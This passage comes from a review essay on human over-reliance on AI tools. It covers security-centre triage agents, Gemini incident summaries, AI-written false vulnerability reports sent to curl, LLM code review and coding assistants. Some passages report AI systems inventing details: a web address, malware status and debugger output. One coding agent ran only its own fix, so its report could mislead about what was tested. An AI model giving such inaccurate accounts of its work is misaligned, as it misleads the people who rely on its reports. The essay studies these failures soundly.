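The analysts often had good reasons to downgrade. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain tickets they closed as benign involved the same tunnelling service, which lets people reach a computer from outside the network. The agent flagged this as suspicious, but the analysts knew that students ran such tunnels all the time. In seven cases, the agent labelled a ticket malicious and the analyst labelled it benign. Six of these were judgement calls. In the other, the agent had plainly misread the alert. The alert's reference notes cited a known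 piece of malware as an example, and the agent reported that malware as present on the computer.

The 38 accepted all-clears are harder to interpret because nobody reinvestigated the tickets independently. Most alerts are harmless, so all 38 may have been correct, but false all-clears were also what most often misled analysts in the Microsoft trial. The record is therefore equally compatible with good judgement and automation bias. Other analysts could help settle the question by reworking the tickets without seeing the drafts.

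The study has better evidence on how the analysts checked the agent's work. At first the agent reported its look-ups as text, and analysts would not rely on them. One insisted on repeating every query by hand. They used the agent on only three of the analysed tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then added software that took a screenshot of the source page at each look-up. The language model handled only text, so it could not have invented the images. Use rose from 1.4% of the centre's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of the later tickets and added their own on 51 tickets.

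Screenshots were one of several changes, as analysts also gained experience and learned to customise the agent's instructions. Analysts may also keep a screenshot without reading it, because the centre's reports usually include them. Even a genuine screenshot can support a false conclusion. When the agent misread the reference notes, it looked up the malware on a reputation site, and a screenshot of that page would have been genuine but irrelevant.

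The agent also once named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst caught the error by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this catch as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but it is a single case, and analysts sent the agent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. They may have checked the others by reading the agent's displayed steps, which would leave no message.

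The three heaviest users all said the agent saved them time, and the researchers put the saving at 30% to 50%. The recorded times support two of the three users. One closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with the user's own estimate of 15 by hand, and another took 9.9 minutes, compared with an estimate of 10 to 20. The third reported saving ten minutes a ticket but took 20.6 minutes, compared with estimates of 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The recorded times include interruptions, so they may understate the benefit.

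By the last two weeks, one analyst said of the agent, "I don't work tickets without the Companion". The researchers who evaluated the agent also built it, and they note that analysts used it at their own risk, without official approval. People may check a tool's output less once their employer endorses it. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-month study inside a multinational company, where 18 security staff also moved from scepticism to sustained use as researchers refined the tools with them. Sustained use shows that staff found the tools worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether they caught the tools' errors.

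### Errors in incident summaries

At Google, analysts finish an investigation by writing a summary for auditors, lawyers and the people affected, who may have no other account of what happened. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025), Kramer, Rosique and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise 50 closed incidents. Eighteen Google analysts took part in the study, 12 of them with more than ten years' experience.

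Fifteen analysts first made 211 comparisons between the model's summaries and the originals colleagues had written, shown in random order. They preferred the human version 61% of the time. They cited factual errors in the model's version in 42% of comparisons and in the human version in 4%, and missing details in the model's version in 35%. Several analysts judged each summary, so 42% is a share of comparisons, not of summaries. One of the model's summaries implied that malware had been blocked before it ran, though its first stage had run. Another gave an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware.

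Kramer and colleagues then tested the model as an assistant. Analysts edited 75 of its drafts and reported correcting factual errors "somewhat" or more in 44% of them. That is close to the 42% from the comparisons, which suggests that analysts notice errors about as often when editing a draft as when judging it against another. Neither figure reflects errors that the analysts missed, and the researchers did not count the errors left after editing, so we don't know whether the analysts caught them all. Analysts left about a quarter of the drafts almost unchanged. Some of those were probably good, since analysts reported no factual corrections in 36% of drafts.

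In 150 comparisons, two other analysts preferred the edited drafts to the original human summaries 77% of the time. But of the 13 editors who answered a survey, five thought that starting from the model's draft gave better summaries, five thought that starting from scratch did, and three saw no difference. The editors may have underrated the model's help, or the judges may have rewarded polish and missed errors. The original summaries also came from live work, when their writers may have had less time. A fairer test would have compared the edited drafts with the 67 other summaries that analysts wrote from scratch during the experiment.

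One participant said that writing a summary made them step back and confirm that the investigation had followed every lead. An analyst who edits a model's fluent draft could lose that check even if every sentence in it is true. The error rates come from a 2024 model and probably overstate those of current systems.

### When checking costs more than it saves

Several of Google's analysts complained about having to fact-check drafts. One said that fixing a draft with made-up details took longer than writing a new summary. On average, analysts spent 250 seconds on a summary when they started from a draft and 310 seconds when they wrote it from scratch, but the difference could be due to chance.

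A simple rule describes when a draft saves time, assuming that the analyst checks every draft and redoes the whole job if it fails:

checking time ÷ time to do the job alone < share of drafts that pass the check

Suppose a ticket takes 15 minutes by hand. If checking the agent's draft takes five minutes, using the agent saves time overall as long as more than a third of its drafts pass. If checking means repeating most of the look-ups and takes 12 minutes, more than 80% must pass. The screenshots may have mattered so much at the university because they made checking quicker, even though they didn't make the agent more accurate. But the rule counts only time, and an analyst would save even more of it by skipping the check.

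*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and staff who test defences by attacking them. In almost all interviews, participants rated over-reliance highest of five risks of language models, above invented facts and leaks of confidential data. The researchers had supplied the list of risks, which may have made over-reliance more prominent.

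A few participants admitted they did not always verify the model's output. Most described human review as necessary, and some said their team already did it. Thurner and colleagues warn that participants may have exaggerated how thoroughly they check. One manager predicted that staff who found the model reliable would start to "skip the review, because it's easier", until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing. Participants also blamed lapses in review on time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and feeling less responsible for a shared decision.

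Their proposed safeguards were based less on practice than their worries were. Almost all of them suggested having the model retrieve relevant documents before it answers, so that it relies less on memory, but only one reported using this. A majority wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. The field study and the phishing trial give that some support, since analysts readily dismissed alarms but seldom corrected mistaken all-clears. However, this approach would also add to the false alarms that security centres bought these tools to reduce. The same manager's model already kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft.

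Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 posts from security forums on Reddit. Posters reported real gains in efficiency, but they limited what they let models do alone because they doubted the models' reliability and had to check the output. Posts about tools people had adopted focused more on low-risk tasks with easily verified results. The researchers could not confirm who the posters were, and forum posts, like interviews, record only what people say about their checking.

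### A small experiment with students

Unlike these studies, *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) compared people with and without a language model on the same security decisions. The participants were 21 master's students with a background in cybersecurity. Eleven worked unaided and ten could use any language model. The tasks ranged from spotting phishing emails to matching defences with types of attack.

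The students with a model did better on most of the routine tasks. The gap was largest for a legitimate message, which 88% of them recognised as safe, compared with 18% of the unaided group. They were less consistent on one of the hard questions, where several chose automated response or decoy systems instead of the right answer, which was for organisations to share information about threats. When matching defences to attacks, they also tended to recommend redundancy (spare systems that keep a service running) against attacks it does little to stop.

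Pekaric and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that models help with routine decisions but can mislead people on harder ones. The evidence that models misled people on harder decisions is weak, because the researchers did not plant errors and the published results do not link the models' advice to individual answers. The students may have received bad advice or rejected good advice. Some did not use a model on every task. The groups were convenience samples, and their average ages differed by more than four years. With about ten people in each group, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 88% to 18%, but it could easily explain a few wrong answers on one hard question. The results justify a larger experiment with working analysts and known errors.

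### The curl maintainers and the false reports

The maintainers of curl had the opposite experience: fluent but false text did not persuade them. curl is free software for transferring data, and it runs in phones, cars and billions of other devices. Outsiders report possible security holes to a small team led by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. From April 2019 the project also ran a bug bounty, which paid for valid reports.

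*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a curl security team of seven that was receiving three or four reports a week. Assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved several members. Most reports did not describe a real security problem. When a report seemed plausible, the team asked questions and ran any code that was supposed to demonstrate the flaw.

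Language models made false vulnerability reports easy to write. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one that named a function that did not exist in curl, described a crash that never happened, and included made-up debugger output. The maintainers could confirm this by reading the code and trying to reproduce the crash, but checking the report probably took them far longer than writing it had taken its author.

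They tried to discourage such reports before giving up on the bounty. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that Stenberg added a form asking people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. He also tried banning users, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he announced that payments would stop on 31 January 2026. In its notice, reproduced in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

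The curl maintainers still found some AI reports useful. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew by January of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model found one confirmed vulnerability. AISLE (2026), which sells an AI tool for finding such flaws, says that its tool then found six, and that one curl release had a record 18.

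In late August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security tool showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE's tool found six more vulnerabilities within days. AISLE stands to gain from that comparison. Still, anyone who had taken the two empty results as proof that curl had no vulnerabilities left would have made an omission error.

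By October, the problem had largely shifted from false reports to real bugs whose security impact was misjudged. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) describes AI-assisted reports as "typically accurate and correct", though too wordy. In slides from the same month, he adds that they are often wrong about security. A report may describe a real bug that no attacker could exploit, and establishing that takes longer than showing that a bug doesn't exist. In *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) counted about ten new reports a day, roughly 20 times the rate a year earlier. Even if each took one person only two hours, that would be 20 hours of work a day.

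The team had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting at that point. From 26 October it asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the key maintainers as strained and overloaded, and the change as part of a strategy for survival. On 5 November, a free Anthropic scanning service that the project had joined sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, along with 23 ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The service rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. Each claim came with a way to reproduce it, and many with a suggested fix.

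### Why the maintainers were harder to mislead

The maintainers expected errors, because most reports had been wrong even before language models became common. If they believed a false report, they themselves wasted work and damaged a reputation that some of them depend on for paid support contracts. They could also ask for a reproduction. For example, anyone can test a report that curl crashes on a certain input by running curl on that input.

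An analyst reading an agent's all-clear has few of these advantages. The agent is usually right, and the harm from a missed intrusion may appear months later and fall on someone else. Like the phishing agent's all-clears, the message also gives her few specific claims to test.

This explanation is an inference from one project. Nobody has measured how many false reports the maintainers accepted or how many genuine ones they dismissed, so their resistance could have included some under-reliance. Stenberg argued in October that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI found them leaves users exposed. Over-reliance was clearer among the people who sent the false reports, who could pass on a model's output without bearing the consequences of its mistakes. Stenberg suspects that some people now submitting AI-written code changes do not understand them, and the project has limited each contributor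 to two open proposals at a time.

As reports improve, the maintainers have less reason to expect errors, and the research on prescribing suggests that people check accurate systems less. Requiring a reproduction guards against invented bugs even when the maintainers are tired or trusting. However, reproducing a bug does not establish whether it is a security hole, and Stenberg says the reports now tend to get this wrong.

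## Code review that starts from a model's review

When a programmer changes a shared program, a colleague usually reads the change before it takes effect. On sites such as GitHub, the programmer submits the change as a pull request. The reviewer comments on particular lines, asks for corrections, and approves or refuses the change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice back to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, which in some cases caught up to 80% of errors before testing began. Today's reviews are quicker and less formal. Reviewers look for bugs and for code that works but will be hard to maintain, and teams also use review to spread knowledge of the code.

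The curl maintainers judged claims that outsiders submitted, but a code reviewer has to find problems herself and can miss one by not looking at the right line. A language model can now review the change first and give her a list of comments to start from.

### Three ways to start a review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how such a list affects the reviewer. They recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience, 28 of whom were working as developers at the time. The developers reviewed small programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch and a maze generator. The researchers planted a total of 48 problems across six programs, each in a Java and a Python version. Faults in what the program did made up 22% of the problems in Java and 36% in Python. The rest made the code harder to maintain, for example by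 duplicating a condition. Earlier research had found a similar mix in real reviews.

In one condition, the developers reviewed the code without an existing review to start from. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and could keep, edit or delete its comments. The last condition simulated a tool that finds everything important. For this, the researchers wrote comments on every planted problem, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told the developers that the whole review was automatic. Each condition had 24 reviews of the same set of programs, and the researchers recorded more than 50 hours of work.

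| | No starting review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the starting review (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Of these, problems the developer kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines with comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
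| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

### What the reviewers kept and what they missed

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT raised, though the averages in the table give about 81%. Keeping them was mostly reasonable, since many were valid but minor. Two outside developers rated each problem's severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the extra ones that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's extra ones averaged 1.6. One of ChatGPT's comments was that a method's logic was sound but that comments should be added to explain it. Reviews that began with ChatGPT's list averaged 28 sentences, compared with 16 for unaided reviews, so the programmer who wrote the code has more to read.

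The longer reviews reported more low-severity problems but no more of the planted ones, which Tufano and colleagues treat as high-severity. That label is loose, because the two raters agreed only modestly and most of the planted problems concerned maintenance. The result is therefore not specifically about dangerous bugs.

The result is still poor, because ChatGPT's reviews already listed 42% of the planted problems on average. Unaided reviewers found about half of all planted problems. If developers with ChatGPT's list had also found half of the 58% it missed, they would have ended up with about 71%.

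42% + (50% × 58%) = 71%

Reviewers who had ChatGPT's list ended up with 50% of the problems, so they found only about one in seven of those ChatGPT had missed. This estimate is rough because it mixes means with medians and the problems ChatGPT missed were probably harder for people too. The sample is also small, and judging by the paper's regression, the true share of problems found with ChatGPT's list could plausibly be from a third to two-thirds.

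As a group, reviewers who started from ChatGPT's list also commented on fewer different lines than unaided reviewers (371 against 484), although individual reviews covered about as many lines in each condition. Some of this overlap is automatic, since two people who keep the same comment from the list have commented on the same line, so it doesn't prove that anyone searched less. The planted problems are better evidence that reviewers searched less.

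Developers took longer on average when they had a starting review, even a perfect one, because they had to read each comment and check it against the code, but the differences in time were not statistically significant. Developers who had found half the planted problems were about as confident in their reviews as those who had all of them, so their confidence did not indicate whether they had missed anything.

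Developers benefited from relying on the complete review. They kept nearly all of its comments and so reported nearly all the planted problems, twice the share that unaided reviewers found.

### How correct comments can lead to a missed bug

One program in the experiment converted numbers between formats. ChatGPT missed a bug the researchers had planted in it, which made the program use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

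Suppose a reviewer opens this program with nine of ChatGPT's comments attached, each a claim about a particular line. She goes to the line, decides whether the claim is right, perhaps rewords it, and moves to the next. By the ninth comment she has seen much of the file, but she has mostly been reading it to check those claims. The hexadecimal line has no comment, so nothing prompts her to ask which base it should use. Without the list, she would have had to ask a question like that about every line. She has also spent half an hour on the file and has nine problems to report, which makes it easier to stop.

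Every comment the reviewer submits may be true even though she misses the bug. A researcher who counted only the wrong comments she accepted would then find no over-reliance. Her mistake is an omission error, like those of the mammogram readers who missed cancers their software had not marked. It differs from ordinary anchoring because the model's review influenced where she looked rather than what she thought of any particular line.

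The sequence is an inference, since Tufano and colleagues recorded actions in the editor and not eye movements. But attention in code review is easy to steer even without a model. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 people were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. In another, by Spadini and colleagues, existing comments helped reviewers find certain types of bug they would otherwise have missed. A starting list can therefore help reviewers find problems like those on it. Tufano and colleagues recommend running the automated review only after the human one, which saves no time but lets the reviewer search without prompting from the model.

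### Model reviewers in 2026

GPT-4's 42% is out of date, at least for short programs. In newer tests, a model is given a written requirement and a function, and must judge whether the function meets the requirement. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models this way, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that they often rejected correct code. Asking the models to explain the rejection and propose a fix made this worse. According to Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, the share of correct programs they rejected rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, averaged across models and benchmarks.

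Farrag audited the study's benchmarks and found that the original code had never run the tests in one of them. Farrag then repeated the study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. On the audited programs, the models accepted about 1% of buggy code, whether the prompt asked for a verdict alone or also for an explanation and a fix. They rejected 10.6% of correct programs with the first prompt and 16.0% with the second.

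Many of those rejections turned out to be justified. Further checks found 79 supposedly correct programs that failed on valid inputs. One task asked for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input and gave 4 as the answer for 5, although the factorial of 4 is 24, which is not divisible by 5. With the faulty programs removed, the false rejection rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked hardest for faults in programs that the models had rejected. Anyone who had trusted the benchmark over the models would have relied on the models too little.

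Stronger models raise fewer false alarms. With the longer prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the audited correct programs, compared with 18.6% for Haiku. Permission to run code did not obviously help. OpenAI's coding agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, accepted none of 157 buggy programs but rejected 18.2% of 143 correct ones. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it issued commands, it ran only its own fix and not the submitted program. A developer who reads that the agent ran the code could easily take this as evidence against her own program.

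Real changes are harder to review than short functions with a written requirement. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested review agents on pull requests from real projects, each with one known defect, and the best caught about a third. The systems included one built on GPT-5.2, which is older than the models Farrag tested, so current agents may do better. A language model wrote the reference comments, which may have introduced errors. These limitations don't justify dismissing the large gap between 99% on short functions and about a third on pull requests.

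### One hundred reviews, ten buggy programs

Farrag works out what his corrected rates would mean for a developer who receives 100 reviews when ten of the programs are buggy.

| Per 100 programs, 10 of them buggy | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 25% | 35% |
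| Fixes that make a buggy program pass its tests | none | 9.2 |

When the models give explanations and fixes, the developer has about 15 rejections to check for every 100 programs, and about ten of them are right. At these rates the models would approve one buggy program in every 1,250 submissions, so reading the approvals would be a poor use of her time.

She could also apply every fix without checking it. Out of 100 programs, ten of them buggy, the fixes would fail for about 0.7 of the buggy ones. Models also proposed fixes for programs that were already correct, and 29% of those fixes failed the tests or did not run, which would break about 1.5 more programs. Adding the 0.1 buggy programs that the models missed leaves roughly 2.3 faulty programs, down from ten. Running the tests on each fix before applying it would catch most of the remaining faults, if the project's tests cover the behaviour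 in question.

The opposite policy is worse, because a developer who grew tired of false alarms and dismissed every rejection would keep all ten bugs. The explanations are usually specific, which makes rejections easier to check. Model judges rated 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections as identifying the actual defect, although Farrag did not compare these judgements with human ones.

The same habits would have different results on real pull requests. If an agent catches a third of defects, it will flag about three of every ten, and a developer who reads only what it flags could handle every comment correctly and still release the other seven. This is much closer to the position of Tufano and colleagues' reviewers, who also started from a list that covered less than half of the problems.

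*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. Tufano's reviewers kept a far larger share of the model's comments, but keeping a comment only passes it on to the programmer, whereas adopting a suggestion changes the code. The low adoption rate for agents could reflect poor suggestions or under-reliance on good ones. Adopted agent suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than adopted human ones did, which is some reason for caution.

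### Checking the flags but not the gaps

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the trade publication LeadDev. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and benefits from the impression that human reviewers cannot keep up. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. Although 82% said that developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, only 26% were very confident that they understood such code as thoroughly as human-written code.

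About 74% said that a person always or usually verified what an AI review tool flagged. But only 22% said their organisations tracked defects that reached production, so most may have no good measure of how much their tools and reviewers miss.

### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a newer experiment by Singh and colleagues (unrelated to the eSentire study) in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a human or an AI as the author. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but the label made no statistically supported difference. This is the most direct evidence on wrong approvals, and it suggests that the difficulty of checking matters more than any special trust in AI. Agents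 could still make the problem worse by producing larger changes.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. They looked at the code with that label for longer, by up to 60% when it was more complex, but scanned it no more thoroughly. Twenty of the 32 said they had applied the same criteria regardless of the label. The code contained planted faults, but the study did not measure how many the participants found, so the extra time may not have helped them find more.

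In Iannone, Camporese and colleagues' *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between two fixes for each of four real security holes. Language models had written every fix. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two and let them choose again. Most participants ignored the label, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted that the label was why. A reviewer with this prejudice could reject a good fix because a model wrote it.

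Reviewers also say they are stricter with AI-written code. In Rahman and colleagues' own survey of 239 practitioners, 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19% for a human-written one. But it is hard to stay strict when there is a lot of code to review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce.

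Many agent-written changes get no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined projects that received pull requests from both agents and people. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but 58% of those had reviews only from agents. So about 30% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review by a person, although maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment.

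People who review agents' work approve more of it over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 28% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42% in the last tenth, while average line comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

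Yu and colleagues think that habituation explains this better than justified trust, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. But a reviewer who finds fewer problems will write fewer comments however carefully she reads, and the agents received updates during the period. Using a statistical model, the researchers attribute the change to each reviewer's experience rather than the date, but the two are hard to separate because everyone gains experience as time passes. Yu and colleagues also had no count of bugs in the approved changes, which would have helped distinguish careless approval from better code.

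## Writing and debugging code with an assistant

A developer who writes code with an assistant is also the first reviewer of that code. She describes what she wants or starts typing, and the assistant proposes lines that she can accept, edit or delete. If she accepts a line with a security hole, she has made a commission error before any colleague opens the change. Two experiments from 2022 tested whether using an assistant makes programs less secure, and they led to different conclusions.

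### Two early experiments that disagreed

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) used short programming tasks that each contained a well-known security trap. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) used one larger assignment, a program that stores a shopping list. In both experiments, the assistant ran on a version of Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and all participants could search the internet.

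| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People with the assistant | 33 | 29 |
| People without it | 14 | 29 |
| Students | 85% | nearly all |
| Work | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Eleven related functions in C |
| Time allowed | Two hours | Two weeks |
| Form of the assistance | A separate window to query and copy from | Suggestions that appear while typing |
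| Conclusion | Less secure code on four of five tasks | Little difference in severe bugs |

Perry's groups were small enough that the results are easiest to read as counts of people.

| Task | Secure answers with the assistant (of 33) | Secure answers without it (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 7 (21%) | 6 (43%) |
| Sign a message | 1 (3%) | 3 (21%) |
| Open files from one folder only | 4 (12%) | 4 (29%) |
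| Add a record to a database | 12 (36%) | 7 (50%) |
| Format a number in C | 7 (21%) | 2 (14%) |

The folder task shows how the assistant could lead people into a mistake. The function had to open a file only if it was inside the folder "/safedir". The assistant often proposed code that checked whether the file's path began with that name. The path "/safedir/../etc/passwd" passes this check, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it leads out of the safe folder to a list of the computer's users. Participants who avoided this mistake mostly knew about it already or found it while searching the internet. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with an assistant may have searched less, which would be automation bias in the strict sense.

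On every task, people with the assistant also rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the unaided group did. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, people with the assistant rated its security 3.5 out of 5 on average, and people without it rated it 2.0. But the 2.0 is the average of only two people's ratings.

The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is also weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Some direct comparisons on single tasks were statistically significant. But when the researchers adjusted for security training, student status and years of programming, the assistant's effect was not significant on any single task after correction for multiple tests. Across all five tasks, it just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.056).

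Sandoval and colleagues tested whether the assistant raised the rate of severe bugs per line of code by more than 10%. They borrowed that margin from medical trials, where researchers use it to decide whether a new drug's side effects are acceptable. Three of them read every program together without knowing whether its writer had used the assistant. They could rule out an increase of more than 10% for functions that compiled, or could be turned into a runnable program, but the evidence fell just short for functions that also passed the basic tests.

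A bug rate per line does not show how much code people finished. The assisted group produced 204 functions that compiled, containing 451 severe bugs, while the unaided group produced 139, containing 290. Both groups averaged about two severe bugs per function, but the assisted group produced over 50% more bugs in total. Whether this counts as harm depends on whether the unaided students would eventually have finished the remaining functions, since they would probably have added bugs at the same rate.

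Some errors came from the assistant. In the assisted group, 24 people's code contained a memory bug in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, and for 17 of them the bug first appeared in a suggestion. The average barely changed because people writing by hand also made many mistakes. Participants wrote 60% of the assisted group's code themselves and introduced 63% of its bugs.

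This helps explain the disagreement. An assistant that makes about as many mistakes as its user will not change the total much, and students make many mistakes in C. Perry's C task fits this explanation, since the assistant made no clear difference there. Perry's other tasks mostly depended on a fact that a search could supply, such as which library is safe, so an assistant that replaced the search could do more damage. Sandoval's participants also had two weeks and a set of ready-made tests, though the tests checked whether the program worked, not whether it was secure. Chance may also explain some of the disagreement, because both sets of results are compatible with a modest increase in security bugs.

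### Professional developers

About seven of the 105 people in the two experiments wrote code for a living. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing site. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without AI. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the harder one was to read the number of unread messages in a user's Gmail account with the user's permission.

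Copilot helped developers get their code working. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without. Everyone finished the easier task, in 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without.

None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For example, every encrypted connection lacked a check that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could pose as the server. Because every program failed, the experiment can't show whether Copilot makes failure more likely. Mistakes that only some developers made also differed little between the groups. For example, 19 developers without Copilot and 18 with it used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or did not specify one.

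Few developers realised that their code was insecure. They acknowledged it in eight cases when they worked alone and in three when they used Copilot. This difference was not statistically significant. It is in the same direction as Perry's finding on confidence, but the results also show that developers can be badly overconfident without an assistant.

The researchers had told the developers that security would count, yet only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. One of them asked for a security review, received sensible recommendations, and finished the task without following them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code in its first answer accepted any server's certificate as genuine, and Copilot corrected this only when the developer asked it to check again.

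Mousavi and colleagues later added a request for a security review to the end of 38 saved conversations. Copilot then corrected the outdated protocol in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing name check in 42%. In the Gmail programs, it mentioned none of three flaws in how the programs obtained permission. A model may therefore be able to fix a problem it had not mentioned, so a user who relies on it to point out problems could make an omission error.

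A third early experiment, by Asare and colleagues, tested 25 students and professionals. According to a summary by Mousavi and colleagues, Copilot improved security only on the more complex problem. Together, the four experiments give no good reason to think that an assistant generally makes code less secure, though it can when it replaces a search for the right method. All four used models that are now well out of date, and current ones may avoid more of these traps without a reminder.

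### When a proof tool rejects wrong fixes

Security holes are easy to miss because insecure code usually runs normally. By contrast, participants in Huang, Mustafin and colleagues' *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) could check their fixes immediately and reliably. They had two hours to repair nine faulty programs in Eiffel, a language in which programmers state what each function must guarantee. After each attempt, they pressed a button and a tool tried to prove mathematically that the code always met the guarantee. Ten participants could consult GPT-4o mini, and fifteen had no AI. Neither group could use a search engine.

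The unaided group solved more tasks and submitted fewer wrong solutions. Nobody using the model solved the hardest task, which was to find the first occurrence of a value in a sorted list.

Participants could see whenever the model's fix had failed, and a fix pasted from the model became part of a final version only once. They still lost time to what Huang and colleagues call a hallucination loop. The model proposes a plausible but wrong repair, the proof fails, and the programmer asks again or tries small variations of the same idea. A failed proof shows that the repair is wrong, but not whether the idea behind it was mistaken or just needed one more change, so each new attempt looks like progress as long as the programmer keeps the model's diagnosis.

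One participant made the opposite error on the hardest task. The model listed faults, some real and some not. The participant tried its suggestions one at a time, became frustrated, and gave up before reaching the correct one.

Novices, whom the researchers defined as people with less than five years' programming experience, did much better with the model than without it, perhaps because it supplied knowledge they lacked. Experienced programmers did worse with it, though the difference was smaller. The model is unlikely to have caused their worse results, because they hardly used it. They sent about five prompts on average, compared with 25 for novices, and used its output about once, compared with ten times. Those who knew Eiffel especially well even seemed to benefit from the model, which is some evidence against the idea that it distracts experts.

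The model group had only ten people, so splitting it by experience leaves a handful on each side, and one or two strong programmers could produce or erase the pattern. All four volunteers who failed to turn up were from the model group. Huang and colleagues say that their numbers don't justify detailed statistical analysis. GPT-4o mini was also a small model even in 2025, and models have been trained on far less Eiffel than Python. The loops are the more useful finding because the researchers observed them directly while watching about 50 hours of recordings.

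### Slower with AI, but convinced of the opposite

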